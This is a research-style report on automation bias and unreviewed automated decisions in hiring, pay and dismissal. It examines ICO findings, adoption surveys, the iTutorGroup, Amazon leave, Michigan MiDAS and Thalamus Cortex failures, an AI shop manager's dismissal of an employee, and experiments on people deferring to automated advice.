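# Automation bias and unreviewed automated decisions in employment: how errors build up before they are found

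## What an automated employment decision is, and when it counts as unreviewed

An automated employment decision is a decision about hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal in which software determines the outcome. The software can be a simple rule in a payroll program or a complex model that scores video interviews. Employers use it mostly because they have more cases than their staff have time to handle. When it goes wrong, someone loses an interview, a week's pay or a job, and because the software usually handles similar cases the same way, the mistake tends to affect other people too.

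A person who reviewed each case before the decision took effect might catch a mistake by the system. Often nobody reviews the cases, or the person formally in charge accepts the system's output without checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. How long a faulty system runs and how many people it harms depend a good deal on which of these arrangements an employer actually has, and employers can misjudge this.

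### One application, three ways to reject it

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical path for a job application in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). An applicant fills in a form or answers a chatbot's questions. The employer's system searches the answers for certain words, skills or qualifications and may score them. High scorers may go through to a hiring manager, while applicants below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter can look at their applications.

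Suppose a graduate applies for a training scheme with a pass mark of 60 out of 100, and the system gives her 54. The next morning she receives a rejection e-mail. The software may have sent it as soon as she was scored below 60. A manager may have opened a dashboard, selected everyone under 60 and clicked "reject". Or a manager may have read her answers and CV, considered whether 54 was a fair mark for them, and decided to reject her. The e-mail reads the same in all three cases, so she can't tell which happened.

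Meaningful human involvement means that a person with the authority, information and competence to change the outcome considers the case before the decision takes effect. Only the manager who read her answers provided it. A junior recruiter who may not overrule the score lacks the authority, one who sees only the 54 lacks the information, and one who doesn't know what a good answer looks like lacks the competence. If someone reads her file only after she complains, that is an appeal, because she has already been rejected. An automated employment decision without meaningful human involvement is an unreviewed decision. This includes rejections made with a bulk click on the dashboard as well as those sent by automatic e-mail.

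The regulator makes the same distinction. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a tool that profiles candidates against traits the hiring manager chose in advance, rejects everyone below a minimum mark with a pre-scripted e-mail, and ranks the rest. Managers interview the top-ranked candidates and reject the others by hand, without considering every application. The ICO counts both sets of rejections as automated, so a candidate can score above the minimum and be rejected by a manager without having had a review.

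### Where software sets the outcome, and what kind of software

Screening is the earliest stage. Once a person is in the job, a time clock can mark them absent, a payroll program can calculate their leave and pay, and a performance system can score them against targets or colleagues. The last stage is dismissal or, on delivery and ride-hailing platforms, deactivation of the account through which a worker gets jobs. A wrong absence mark may lower a performance score, and that score may put someone on a list for dismissal. A manager who checks only the list will find that it matches the records, even though the absence mark was wrong.

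Current and former Meta employees allege roughly this kind of chain in a lawsuit. They say in a court filing, quoted in ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, that Meta used monitoring data, AI tools and algorithmically assisted performance ranking to score staff and select them for layoffs, and that this disadvantaged people on leave.

The kind of software used affects how one would find a fault. One kind is a fixed rule, an instruction that somebody wrote down in full. The standard example is recruiters' "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or holds the required qualification. A "no" ends the application. In its *Key findings* on recruitment, the ICO takes the view that such a question produces no "decision" in the legal sense, because it enforces a static condition without evaluating anything about the candidate.

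That boundary is too narrow for a study of errors, though it may be sensible for data protection law. If someone sets the form to require a licence that the job does not need, or if an applicant with an equivalent foreign qualification has to answer "no", the rule rejects a suitable person as finally as a bad score does. Kill questions are therefore automated employment decisions in the wider sense.

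A learned model bases its scores on patterns in past examples. Nobody wrote out its full scoring rules, so nobody can find a fault just by reading them. Several of the tools the ICO came across probably work this way. Employers used them to score CVs and written answers, to assess candidates through behaviour games, and to predict personality types from the language and tone of video interviews. A common output is a "fit score", based partly on the weights recruiters give to traits such as adaptability or resourcefulness.

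Language-model agents are the newest kind. An agent is a program that uses a language model, the type of system behind chatbots, to carry out a series of actions such as sending e-mails, searching files and holding calls. Fortune (2026) describes a café run by agents from Andon Labs, a startup, where the lead agent posted job listings, screened résumés, conducted phone interviews and made offers without human involvement. An agent's actions depend on the instructions and records it is processing at that moment, so unlike a fixed rule, it may treat two identical cases differently.

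### Support on paper, decision in practice

Software supports a decision when a person weighs its output alongside other factors and could well decide differently, but it makes the decision when its output is applied to the candidate without that weighing. The tool's design does not determine which of these happens. After auditing developers of recruitment tools, the ICO noted in its 2024 report that many providers had not designed or marketed their products to make decisions, but that employers could still use them to do so.

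Its follow-up, *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, looked at whether employers did. According to the report's *Introduction*, the ICO contacted 37 employers because vendors' case studies, privacy notices or careers pages suggested that they used automated tools. It met 16 of them by video and corresponded with the other 21. Employers explained their processes, some demonstrated the software, and the ICO read privacy notices and risk assessments. Participation was voluntary, and the ICO states that it did not carry out an audit or an investigation.

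Most of the employers thought they were unlikely to be making automated decisions in the legal sense, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 probably were.

Sixteen out of 37 is 43%, but this does not estimate the rate among British employers generally, because the ICO sought out likely users. The regulator relied on what employers told and showed it, and its findings do not record how many applications managers opened or for how long. It also did not examine outcomes, so the study does not show how many of the rejections were wrong. However, the employers had good reason to describe their processes favourably to a body that can take action against them, so a conclusion that goes against their own account deserves some extra weight.

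The employers argued that a person was deciding because they required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select by hand the candidates who would go forward. The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* answers this claim with the case of a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's responses and is trained to review all the scores, but in practice gives priority to the greens, reviews some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that these are solely automated decisions.

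The manager's click does not count as a review under the ICO's test, which is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it, or is simply applying the system's outcome without considering whether it was appropriate. The manager had the authority to overturn a red rating and could have read the candidate's answers, but did not consider them. The manager would have clicked the same way if the tool had marked a strong candidate red by mistake, so the click did not protect anyone the tool rated wrongly.

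Pointing to the managers and psychologists who configured the scoring does not help the employer either. The ICO reasons that they did their work long before this candidate applied and could not influence what happened to her in particular.

By contrast, the ICO describes a recruiter who uses a tool that ranks candidates on their interview answers. The recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and responses, has other material such as CVs to hand, and then makes a final decision on each person. This is meaningful human involvement because of what the recruiter does with the tool's output, even if the software is no better than in the red, amber and green case.

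The ICO often found a mixture of reviewed and unreviewed decisions within a single hiring round. Managers weighed up the scores and answers of candidates near the top, but the evidence suggested that they were unlikely to look at those near the bottom. If the tool scores a weak candidate too high, someone will probably notice at the next stage, but a strong candidate scored too low never reaches a stage where someone could notice the error.

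The reason is largely the number of applications. In one ICO example, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career posts. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about 833 hours, or some 21 working weeks. That company uses an assessment because it believes this lets recruiters judge people without relevant experience fairly, but the ICO found that employers filling roles with many applicants used such tools to increase efficiency and hire faster. The ICO describes a tension between efficiency and human involvement, which it found most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

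UK law requires safeguards for solely automated decisions, including a way for the candidate to obtain human intervention. Employers who did not think they were making such decisions had not put these safeguards in place, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. All 16 have since committed to acting on the regulator's recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

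### How common full automation is

The most direct figure comes from Zinc, a background-checking company with a commercial interest in recruitment. According to the ICO, Zinc surveyed 1,000 HR and talent professionals in the UK and found that 37% automated rejections entirely. That figure may be too high, because some respondents may have meant only that software sends the emails after a person has chosen whom to reject. It may also be too low, since the ICO's own conversations suggest that employers who rubber-stamp rejections believe a person is deciding, and they would presumably answer "no". The survey also counted people, not firms or rejections. It supports the claim that full automation of rejections is common in Britain, but it doesn't give a precise rate.

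Official surveys are larger and better documented, but they measure something different. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines algorithmic management as software that fully or partially automates tasks traditionally done by human managers, so a tool that only suggests a rota counts, as does one that disciplines staff. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

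Adoption was generally lower for tools closer to decisions that can harm workers. Tools that evaluate workers, rather than instruct or monitor them, had an adoption rate of 35% in the four European countries and 11% in Japan, though the rate in the United States stayed around 90%. Across all the countries, 14% had tools for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23% for rewarding good performance. These figures don't measure whether a manager reviewed the sanction. Among managers whose firms used such tools, 28% reported unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, which was their most common concern.

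Surveys of algorithmic management in the European Union disagree so widely that the choice of question must explain much of the gap. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, collects them. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey found that algorithmic management affected 42.3% of workers, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey, put the share at 51.3%. A 2024 survey of enterprises found that only 14.5% of firms used it. The surveys differed in wording, and the share of workers can be much higher than the share of firms because a few large employers can account for many workers. EPRS adds that most current applications assist human managers rather than fully automate their decisions. That is probably right about how firms set the tools up, but given the ICO's findings, it may not describe how managers use them.

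### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that, for the first time to its knowledge, an AI boss had fired a human employee. Perrigo (2026) reported the story for TIME in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The case was new because a language model was acting as the manager. Automated dismissal had already happened in gig work, according to a Ukrainian summary of the TIME article, *У США ШІ-менеджер уперше звільнив реального працівника*.

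The agent, Luna, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and managed Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Luna had written an employee handbook that allowed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and reduced hours or termination for repeated lateness after a warning. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna at first excused each incident, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*.

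Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, writing "I don't think we're at termination today" because no formal step was on file. A staff member replied that there had already been several conversations about the lateness, and asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended termination only after this message. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports that Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question" and that it signalled the outcome he wanted. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

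This was a reviewed decision under the definition of meaningful human involvement, because people with the power to refuse knew the facts and considered them before the employee lost the job. It is much less clear that the decision was automated. Luna's first output was a warning. It changed partly because of new information, which any manager would take into account, and partly because of a hint from the people who would later approve the result. Their approval was hardly an independent check on a recommendation they had asked for. *A real-life Terminator* (The Star, 2026) reports that Andon Labs replayed the scenario on other models and said the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, but a question that steered one model could steer the others too. Headlines credited the software with a decision in which people had at least an equal part, whereas employers in the ICO's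 study credited managers with decisions that a score had determined.

The shop's hiring attracted less notice and looks more like unreviewed decision-making. Luna conducted about 20 interviews in calls of 5 to 15 minutes and rejected candidates, including computer science and physics students, for lacking retail experience, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). A guardrail system alerted the lab whenever Luna broke its instructions, but rejecting a good applicant after a short call would not necessarily break any of them. The article doesn't mention anyone reconsidering those applicants.

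## Four documented failures, traced from the error to its discovery

Nobody is known to have checked whether Luna, the agent at Andon Market, rejected anyone it should have hired. People found errors in four other cases, and enough is now public to trace each one from its cause to its discovery.

The four failures had different causes. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, allegedly built an unlawful age limit into its application form. Amazon kept leave approvals and attendance records in separate programs and lost information when transferring it between them. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that inferred fraud from incomplete files. Thalamus, which supplies software to hospitals that train doctors, displayed grades that its program had misread from scanned documents. Distinguishing these causes matters because a check that catches one can easily miss another. They can also occur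 together, as they did in Michigan.

Only iTutorGroup and Amazon made automated employment decisions in the strict sense. Michigan's system handled unemployment benefits, but it is the only case with a count of the errors, because the state later re-examined tens of thousands of the system's findings. The Thalamus software showed grades to people who were choosing whom to interview for a job, but made no decisions itself.

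### A wrong rule: iTutorGroup

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. Its application form asked for a date of birth. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, sued the company in 2022. In its announcement of the settlement, the EEOC (2023) said that iTutorGroup had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older.

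*EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the law firm Seyfarth, corrected the many news reports that called this the agency's first lawsuit over artificial intelligence in hiring. The agency's complaint did not mention AI or machine learning, and a program needs neither to compare a birth date it already has with a cut-off. The alleged rule was similar to a recruiter's kill question, and anyone could have written it in a spreadsheet.

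If the allegation is right, the software did not malfunction. The applicants' birth dates were accurate and the program applied the limits as written, so testing it against its specification would have found no fault. To catch the error, someone who knew discrimination law needed to read the rule before it went live or look at the ages of the people it rejected. One reading would have been enough because the error was systematic, recurring in the same way in every similar case.

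The company probably did not see the rule as a mistake. Somebody had to enter a different age limit for each sex, which is hard to do by accident. The rejections were wrong under the law, but they may have been what the company wanted. If so, a reviewer on its staff who applied the company's own criteria would have confirmed every one.

An applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. According to the trade publication HR Dive, the software rejected her immediately when she gave her real birth date. About a day later she reapplied with a more recent birth date and otherwise identical information, and was offered an interview. Rejected applicants can rarely rule out that someone better applied, but she had changed only one entry and got the opposite result, which left little room for any other explanation. It helped that the form asked for age openly and that the answer came at once. Someone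 who suspects a learned model of discrimination would have to guess which of many details to change.

The EEOC counted more than 200 qualified applicants whom the company rejected because of age. According to Seyfarth, the settlement covered people who applied in March and April 2020, but the rule may have been in force for longer. Seyfarth notes that the company hired thousands of tutors in the United States each year, so losing a couple of hundred applicants would hardly have caused a noticeable staff shortage.

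iTutorGroup agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000, about $1,800 for each rejected applicant. It denied the allegations and argued that its tutors were independent contractors whom the age discrimination law did not cover. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rule existed as described. The settlement also requires the company to notify and interview the people it allegedly rejected, but only if it resumes hiring in the United States. It had stopped hiring there by the time the case ended, more than three years after the rejections.

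### A bad hand-off between systems: Amazon

Amazon had two faults in its handling of leave, one that led to underpayment and another that led to dismissals. Accounts of the case often merge them.

Amazon discovered the pay fault after a complaint from Tara Jones, a warehouse worker in Oklahoma who had a baby in 2020. While still in hospital, she checked her pay stub on her phone and saw $450 instead of the $540 she expected. She contacted the company, which did not resolve the problem quickly, and eventually e-mailed Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive. *How HR mishaps left Amazon workers underpaid and out of jobs* (Brancaccio, Conlon and Garretson, 2021) interviews Jodi Kantor and Karen Weise, the New York Times reporters who uncovered what happened next. The e-mail set off an internal investigation, which concluded that her pay was wrong and that the fault had gone undetected for about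 a year and a half, affecting as many as 179 Amazon sites. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, puts the period at almost two years and adds that Amazon withheld disability benefits from some workers.

The published accounts do not explain exactly how the calculation went wrong, but they help explain why the error lasted. Amazon used to pay outside firms to manage leave and, according to SHRM, took the work over when those firms could not keep up with its growth. It ended up with a patchwork of programs and back-office call centres. A payroll program can process $450 as easily as $540, so somebody has to find the error by comparing the payment with what the worker was entitled to. The person most likely to do that is the worker, who in these cases was ill or caring for a newborn.

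The dismissals arose from the hand-off between the leave and attendance systems. An employee applied for leave and Amazon approved it, but the approval did not reach the attendance software. When the employee did not turn up, that software recorded a no-show, and Amazon's process then treated the person as having abandoned the job. Both systems could hold correct data, since the employee had not clocked in and was not supposed to.

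Amazon did not check the leave records before a dismissal took effect. The check would have required no new information, because Amazon already held the approval. The attendance record alone would not have revealed the mistake.

Human resources staff knew about the errors. Kantor told Brancaccio and colleagues that HR employees at one warehouse after another said the software terminated people who had applied for leave. Staff could try to reinstate those who came back, they said, but very often people just disappeared. Many felt unable to do anything about the cause. The reporters also obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents in which Amazon assessed its own failures. The company therefore had ample evidence, but the staff who saw the errors could at best fix individual cases, and only when a dismissed worker came back to complain.

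The same reporting covers a dismissal that should not count as a software error. Leslie Tullis, who worked at Amazon's headquarters, took protected leave because of domestic violence. Amazon put her on a performance plan, refused to move a deadline, and fired her after she missed it by two days. Washington state's attorney general has alleged illegal retaliation. Her managers knew about the leave, so connecting the programs better would not have helped her.

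Nobody has published a count of the people affected by either fault. In October 2021 Amazon was still identifying and repaying workers, according to Axios' *Amazon shortchanged workers on leave*. The company disputed that the problems were widespread or ongoing. It said fewer than 1% of those taking paid leave had problems, thanks to controls introduced over the previous 18 months. It also cited the pandemic's strain on its systems.

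That percentage is hard to use. It applies to the period after the new controls, so it doesn't show how many people Amazon underpaid before them. It also covers only paid leave, although the reporters found problems with unpaid leave too. Amazon did not say how many people took paid leave. If 100,000 people took it in a year, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 people with a problem. It is also unclear whether Amazon could have counted workers who lost their jobs by mistake and never contacted the company again.

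Amazon told the reporters that in March 2022 it would finish permanently linking the two programs behind the false no-shows, as part of a three-year plan to improve the leave system.

### A wrong inference from incomplete data: Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe system. Robert Charette, a risk-management specialist, reports in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency spent about $44 million on it and wanted, among other things, to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. MiDAS could issue accusations of fraud without the human review that the old system required.

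MiDAS worked from incomplete data. The Detroit Free Press obtained agency records and judges' decisions on the problem, and Government Technology carried its report under the title *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency had failed to transfer some records from the old mainframe, and had corrupted or lost others so thoroughly that even the old system could not reproduce them. MiDAS could also lack information from newer documents. When the claimant Nathan Gazza faxed in a form, the agency stored the scan in a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, and the program issued a fraud finding without the information on the form.

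Robert Kester's case is an example of this inference. Kester, a landscaping worker, left his job in August 2013 and accurately reported to the agency that he had quit. Quitting usually disqualifies a person from benefits, so the agency denied them. MiDAS then produced a finding of fraud, which makes no sense if the program had his report, because he had not hidden the disqualifying fact. At the hearing, the agency's own representative conceded that Kester had committed no fraud, and the judge blamed a glitch in the new system.

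A gap in a file can mean that the claimant concealed information or that the agency lost it. MiDAS could not tell which had happened, and in cases like Kester's it treated the gap as concealment. Amazon's attendance software had a similar weakness, since it recorded a no-show when an approval was missing, but MiDAS also drew a conclusion about the person's honesty. The agency would neither confirm nor deny a problem with the transferred data, so this explanation of the MiDAS errors rests on the judges' decisions and on reports by the agency's consultants.

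Claimants could respond to an accusation, but this was a weak check. Charette writes that the notices almost ensured that some people would admit to fraud by accident. The agency also had reasons not to look closely. Michigan charged a penalty of 400% of the disputed amount, the highest in the country, and the agency's receipts from fraud cases rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The number of suspected frauds rose fivefold. The agency took this as a success, though an increase that large could also come from false alarms.

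MiDAS ran without human verification for about 22 months, from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology, although Charette dates the end to September. The judge threw out the finding against Kester on 29 April 2014, with more than two-thirds of that period still to come. In May 2014 the agency's consultants reported that the source documents for some claims transferred from the old system were often no longer available, and in July another judge wrote that MiDAS had been unable to read fact-finding information. Lawyers and advocates had also noticed a surge in appeals, but the agency ended full automation only after public protest, federal pressure and a lawsuit.

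The different error rates reported for MiDAS come from different sets of cases. The agency first reviewed 22,427 cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. That is about 20,900, which is consistent with Government Technology's figure of at least 20,000 false accusations. Charette reports that a later, larger review separated findings made by software alone from those with some human involvement.

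| Cases reviewed | Findings | Share wrong | Number wrong (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 22,427 | 93% | 20,900 |
| Later review: software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Later review: some human part | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93% and 85% error rates are compatible. The first batch seems likely to fall within the 40,195 findings, though the published figures do not establish this. If it does, the remaining 17,800 or so findings had an error rate of about 75%, which brings the overall rate to 85%. The 93% rate is better known, and Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* still gives it as the system's error rate, but 85% is the better number for the whole period of software-only decisions. Adding the last two rows gives about 44,100 wrong findings out of 62,784, or 70%. The first row is excluded because adding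 it would probably count the same people twice.

The error rate may have dropped from 85% to 44% because the cases that staff handled contained more real fraud, rather than because a person was involved. Nobody assigned cases to staff at random, so the figures can't separate the two explanations. If 56% of the cases that staff handled were real fraud, staff who approved every accusation without reading it would have had an error rate of exactly 44%.

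The figures are also consistent with the opposite explanation. They appear to include only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, which would exclude accusations that staff investigated and dropped. Of 1,000 accusations as accurate as the software's, 850 would be false and 150 true. If staff dropped 732 of the false ones and kept all the true ones, 268 findings would remain, and 118 of them, again 44%, would be wrong even though the review had stopped 86% of the false accusations.

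"Some human part" is also vague. It could mean that an official read the whole file or that somebody handled one form. Still, about 9,900 wrong findings went out even though a person had been involved at some point. Merely having people somewhere in the process would not have given an agency grounds to assume that its findings were sound.

The agency apologised in January 2017. By then, the state had taken wages and tax refunds from people falsely accused, and some of them had lost their homes. According to Carr, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those falsely accused in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings stopped.

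### Misread documents: Thalamus Cortex

New doctors in the United States train in paid hospital posts called residencies. Cortex, a program made by the company Thalamus, lets the staff who run residencies read applications. It also extracts applicants' grades from their medical school transcripts and displays them in a standard form.

Grades from different medical schools are hard to compare. The schools use more than 40 grading scales, and the share of students who receive honours in a core course ranges from none, at schools that grade only pass or fail, to 99.9%. Thalamus' *Methodology for creation and processing of a novel Transcript Normalization Tool* (2025) describes how the tool makes grades comparable. The program takes text directly from transcripts that contain readable text, and a language model transcribes those that are images. A language model then picks out the courses and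 grades for seven standard hospital rotations, such as surgery and paediatrics, and the program works out where each grade places the applicant among students from the same school and period.

A single misread word can matter a good deal at that last step. In the company's example, 80% of students pass a course and 20% fail. The program gives each group the midpoint of its percentile range, so students who passed are placed at the 60th percentile and those who failed at the 10th. If the software read one applicant's "pass" as "fail", the reviewer would see a percentile 50 points too low, even though the transcript was correct.

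Thalamus had some checks. When the software extracted too few characters from a transcript, the program hid the result and showed a link to the original. This could catch a page that the software could barely read, but not one where it extracted enough text and got some of it wrong. Staff also reviewed a sample of transcripts from each school by hand. But the company did not routinely compare every displayed grade with a second document, and the applicants, who knew their own grades, could not see what Cortex displayed.

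Reviewers could begin using the new season's applications on 24 September 2025, and some soon noticed grades that did not match the transcripts. On 6 October, Thalamus acknowledged a small number of such reports in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025). It told programmes to verify grades against the originals and advised applicants not to contact programmes about their transcripts. WIRED later investigated, and the medical journal The Laryngoscope published an article on the tool. Futurism, which summarises both, quotes the journal as finding "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programmes. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq, citing WIRED's report, adds that physicians at a national meeting had watched an applicant's grades change on the screen. The chief executive attributed this to a display fault that occurred when a user clicked too quickly. If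 so, Cortex may have had two separate faults, one in displaying grades and one in reading transcripts.

Thalamus' fullest reply is *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), dated 16 October. It attributes the errors to poor or badly aligned scans rather than to AI "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make things up. The two causes are less distinct than this suggests, because by the company's own account a language model reads the transcripts that are images. The company had also warned in its methodology document that the model might misinterpret ambiguous transcripts or fabricate structure in them.

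In the same reply, Thalamus reports ten inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries, and an accuracy above 99.3%. The first figure measures how often customers complained about a wrong grade, not how often grades were wrong, and most of the inquiries may have concerned something else. The second is the tool's accuracy on a test set of about 20,000 grades after the company had improved it. At 99.3%, about 140 of those grades would be wrong. An applicant can have seven grades on display, so up to 4.9% of applicants could still have at least one error, though fewer would if the errors clustered on the same bad scans. Thalamus has not published the accuracy for the first weeks of the season, when reviewers were already at work.

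Thalamus also stresses that in every case it investigated, the reviewers had found the correct grade in the original documents. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because reviewers who trust the displayed grade don't notice mismatches to report, so the reported cases come mostly from reviewers who check the transcript. The tool is meant to save people from reading transcripts, so the advice to check each grade against the transcript removes much of the reason for using it.

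How long the problem lasted is unclear, partly because the company's dates conflict. Thalamus gave the grade feature's launch date as September 2024 in its methodology document, but as 2020 in both October statements. The AAMC, the association of medical colleges that runs the national application service, gives 2020 as the launch of Cortex as a whole, which may explain the confusion. Thalamus says that accuracy in autumn 2025 was consistent with earlier years. If so, earlier applicants probably had misread grades too, and nobody made the errors public. In 2025 Cortex became free to all programmes using the national service, so many more people were looking at it.

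The number of applicants harmed is also unknown. Thalamus said in mid-October that only about 10% of residency programmes had so far used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants, and that it had no evidence of any effect on interviews. It later told WIRED that about 1,500 programmes were using the tool, according to Futurism. Reviewers can't filter or reject applicants automatically by the extracted grades, so any harm would have come from a reviewer who believed a wrong grade, and that reviewer would have left no record of the reason. Thalamus decided not to e-mail all applicants, saying it wanted to avoid unnecessary panic, so those affected had little chance to object.

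Chad Markey's story has come to represent the whole affair, although it concerns a different problem from the misread grades. Markey applied to 82 programmes, received a run of rejections, and suspected that Cortex had marked him down for medical leave that his records described as voluntary. According to Mondaq, he tested 6,000 artificial applicants on a reconstruction of the software based on the company's patents, and found that the wording of such leave made a large difference. But patents describe what a company might build, so his reconstruction may not match the real software. Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked anyone that season. Only five of the 82 programmes told WIRED that they did not use Cortex, and it is unclear how many of the others did. The evidence for misread grades is much stronger, because the company has admitted them.

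### Who found the errors

In each of these cases, the decisive evidence came from people who did not run the software: an applicant, a warehouse worker on leave, benefit claimants and their lawyers, and hospital staff using a supplier's product. Internal checks may catch faults too, but such cases are rarely documented because an employer that finds a fault in its own tests will usually fix it quietly.

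We know about these failures because somebody found them, and they had features that made them easier to find. The iTutorGroup applicant could apply twice. Jones knew what her pay should have been, Kester knew what he had told the agency, and the hospital reviewers could open the original transcript with one click. A person whom a model scores a few points too low has nothing comparable to check the result against, and the employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The four cases are good evidence of how errors get in and how long they can last even when people are complaining. They do not show how common such errors are or how long they typically last, because they exclude errors that are still undetected or that ended unnoticed.

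| System | How long it ran | Number affected | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTutorGroup age limits (alleged) | At least March and April 2020 | More than 200 applicants | A rejected applicant |
| Amazon leave pay | About 1.5 to 2 years | Unknown, at up to 179 sites | A worker who wrote to the chief executive |
| Amazon false no-shows | Unknown | Unknown | Dismissed workers and HR staff, then reporters |
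| MiDAS fraud findings | About 22 months without human verification | About 44,000 wrong findings, some 34,000 of them by software alone | Claimants, their lawyers and appeal judges |
| Thalamus Cortex grades | At least some weeks in 2025, possibly several seasons | Unknown; ten reported errors | Hospital staff reading applications |

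## Automation bias: why people accept a system's output without checking it

In several of these failures, the organisation already held the document that would have exposed the error. Amazon had the approved leave on record, and hospital reviewers could open the transcript behind a misread grade. Cost and overwork partly explain why so many people didn't look. But psychologists have found that people also check less when a system is usually right, even if they know it makes mistakes.

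### How checking fades

A recruiter might have to approve about 1,000 rejections a month proposed by a new screening tool. At first she opens many of the files because she doesn't know how good the tool is. Nearly all the rejections look right to her. She also has interviews to arrange and managers to answer, so reading files that confirm the tool's recommendations starts to seem a poor use of her time, and she reads fewer of them.

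Suppose a screening tool rejects about 1,000 applicants a month, each rejection has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would recognise a wrong one if she read the file. If she reads 100 files a month, there is a 37% chance that she sees no errors that month, and if she reads only 20, the chance rises to 82%. The tool wrongly rejects about ten people a month in both cases, but a month with no visible errors looks like evidence that the tool works. That gives her a reason to read even fewer files, and if she stops reading them, she sees no errors at all.

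The calculation is probably optimistic, because rare errors are also harder to recognise. A reviewer who has just read 99 sound rejections expects the next one to be sound too, and may skim past the line in the CV that shows the rejection is wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain this kind of lapse through attention. They reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and found that complacency appears when someone has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it. On this account, the recruiter can neglect the rejections without believing that the tool is infallible. She has to arrange the interviews herself, whereas the rejections will go out whether or not she reads them, so she attends to the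 interviews.

### Origins in aviation

Research on automation bias began with pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits on simulated flights. They used the term for errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka divides automation bias errors into two kinds. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a payroll manager might sign off the month's pay because the program shows no warnings, and miss a worker whose leave pay is too low. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a manager might dismiss someone because the attendance software lists them as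 a no-show, although their approved leave form is in the file.

An experiment in Skitka's report measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to 100 events over about an hour. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

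Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a quick look at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students estimated its reliability at about 82% on average. They still relied on it more than that estimate justified.

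Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events against 83.7 for those without it, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. An employer that compared only the totals would correctly conclude that such a tool helps, but would not see that its staff had become much worse at handling cases where it fails.

Students using a joystick in a simulator are doing a very different task from recruiters reviewing CVs. The simulator's gauges plainly showed the right answer, which a CV rarely does, so a tool's errors should, if anything, be harder to catch in hiring.

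### Recruiters who trusted the tool less and followed it more

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, tested 694 French professionals who select staff as part of their work. Each read an advertisement for a human resources manager and two CVs, one a close fit for the job and the other clearly weaker. Some received no advice, while others received a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or a fictional AI product. Both sources recommended the stronger candidate to some participants and the weaker candidate to others.

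When asked, participants said they trusted the human expert more, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. Their choices went the other way.

| Advice received | Share who ranked the weaker candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from a human expert | 40.0% |
| Wrong advice from an algorithm | 55.4% |

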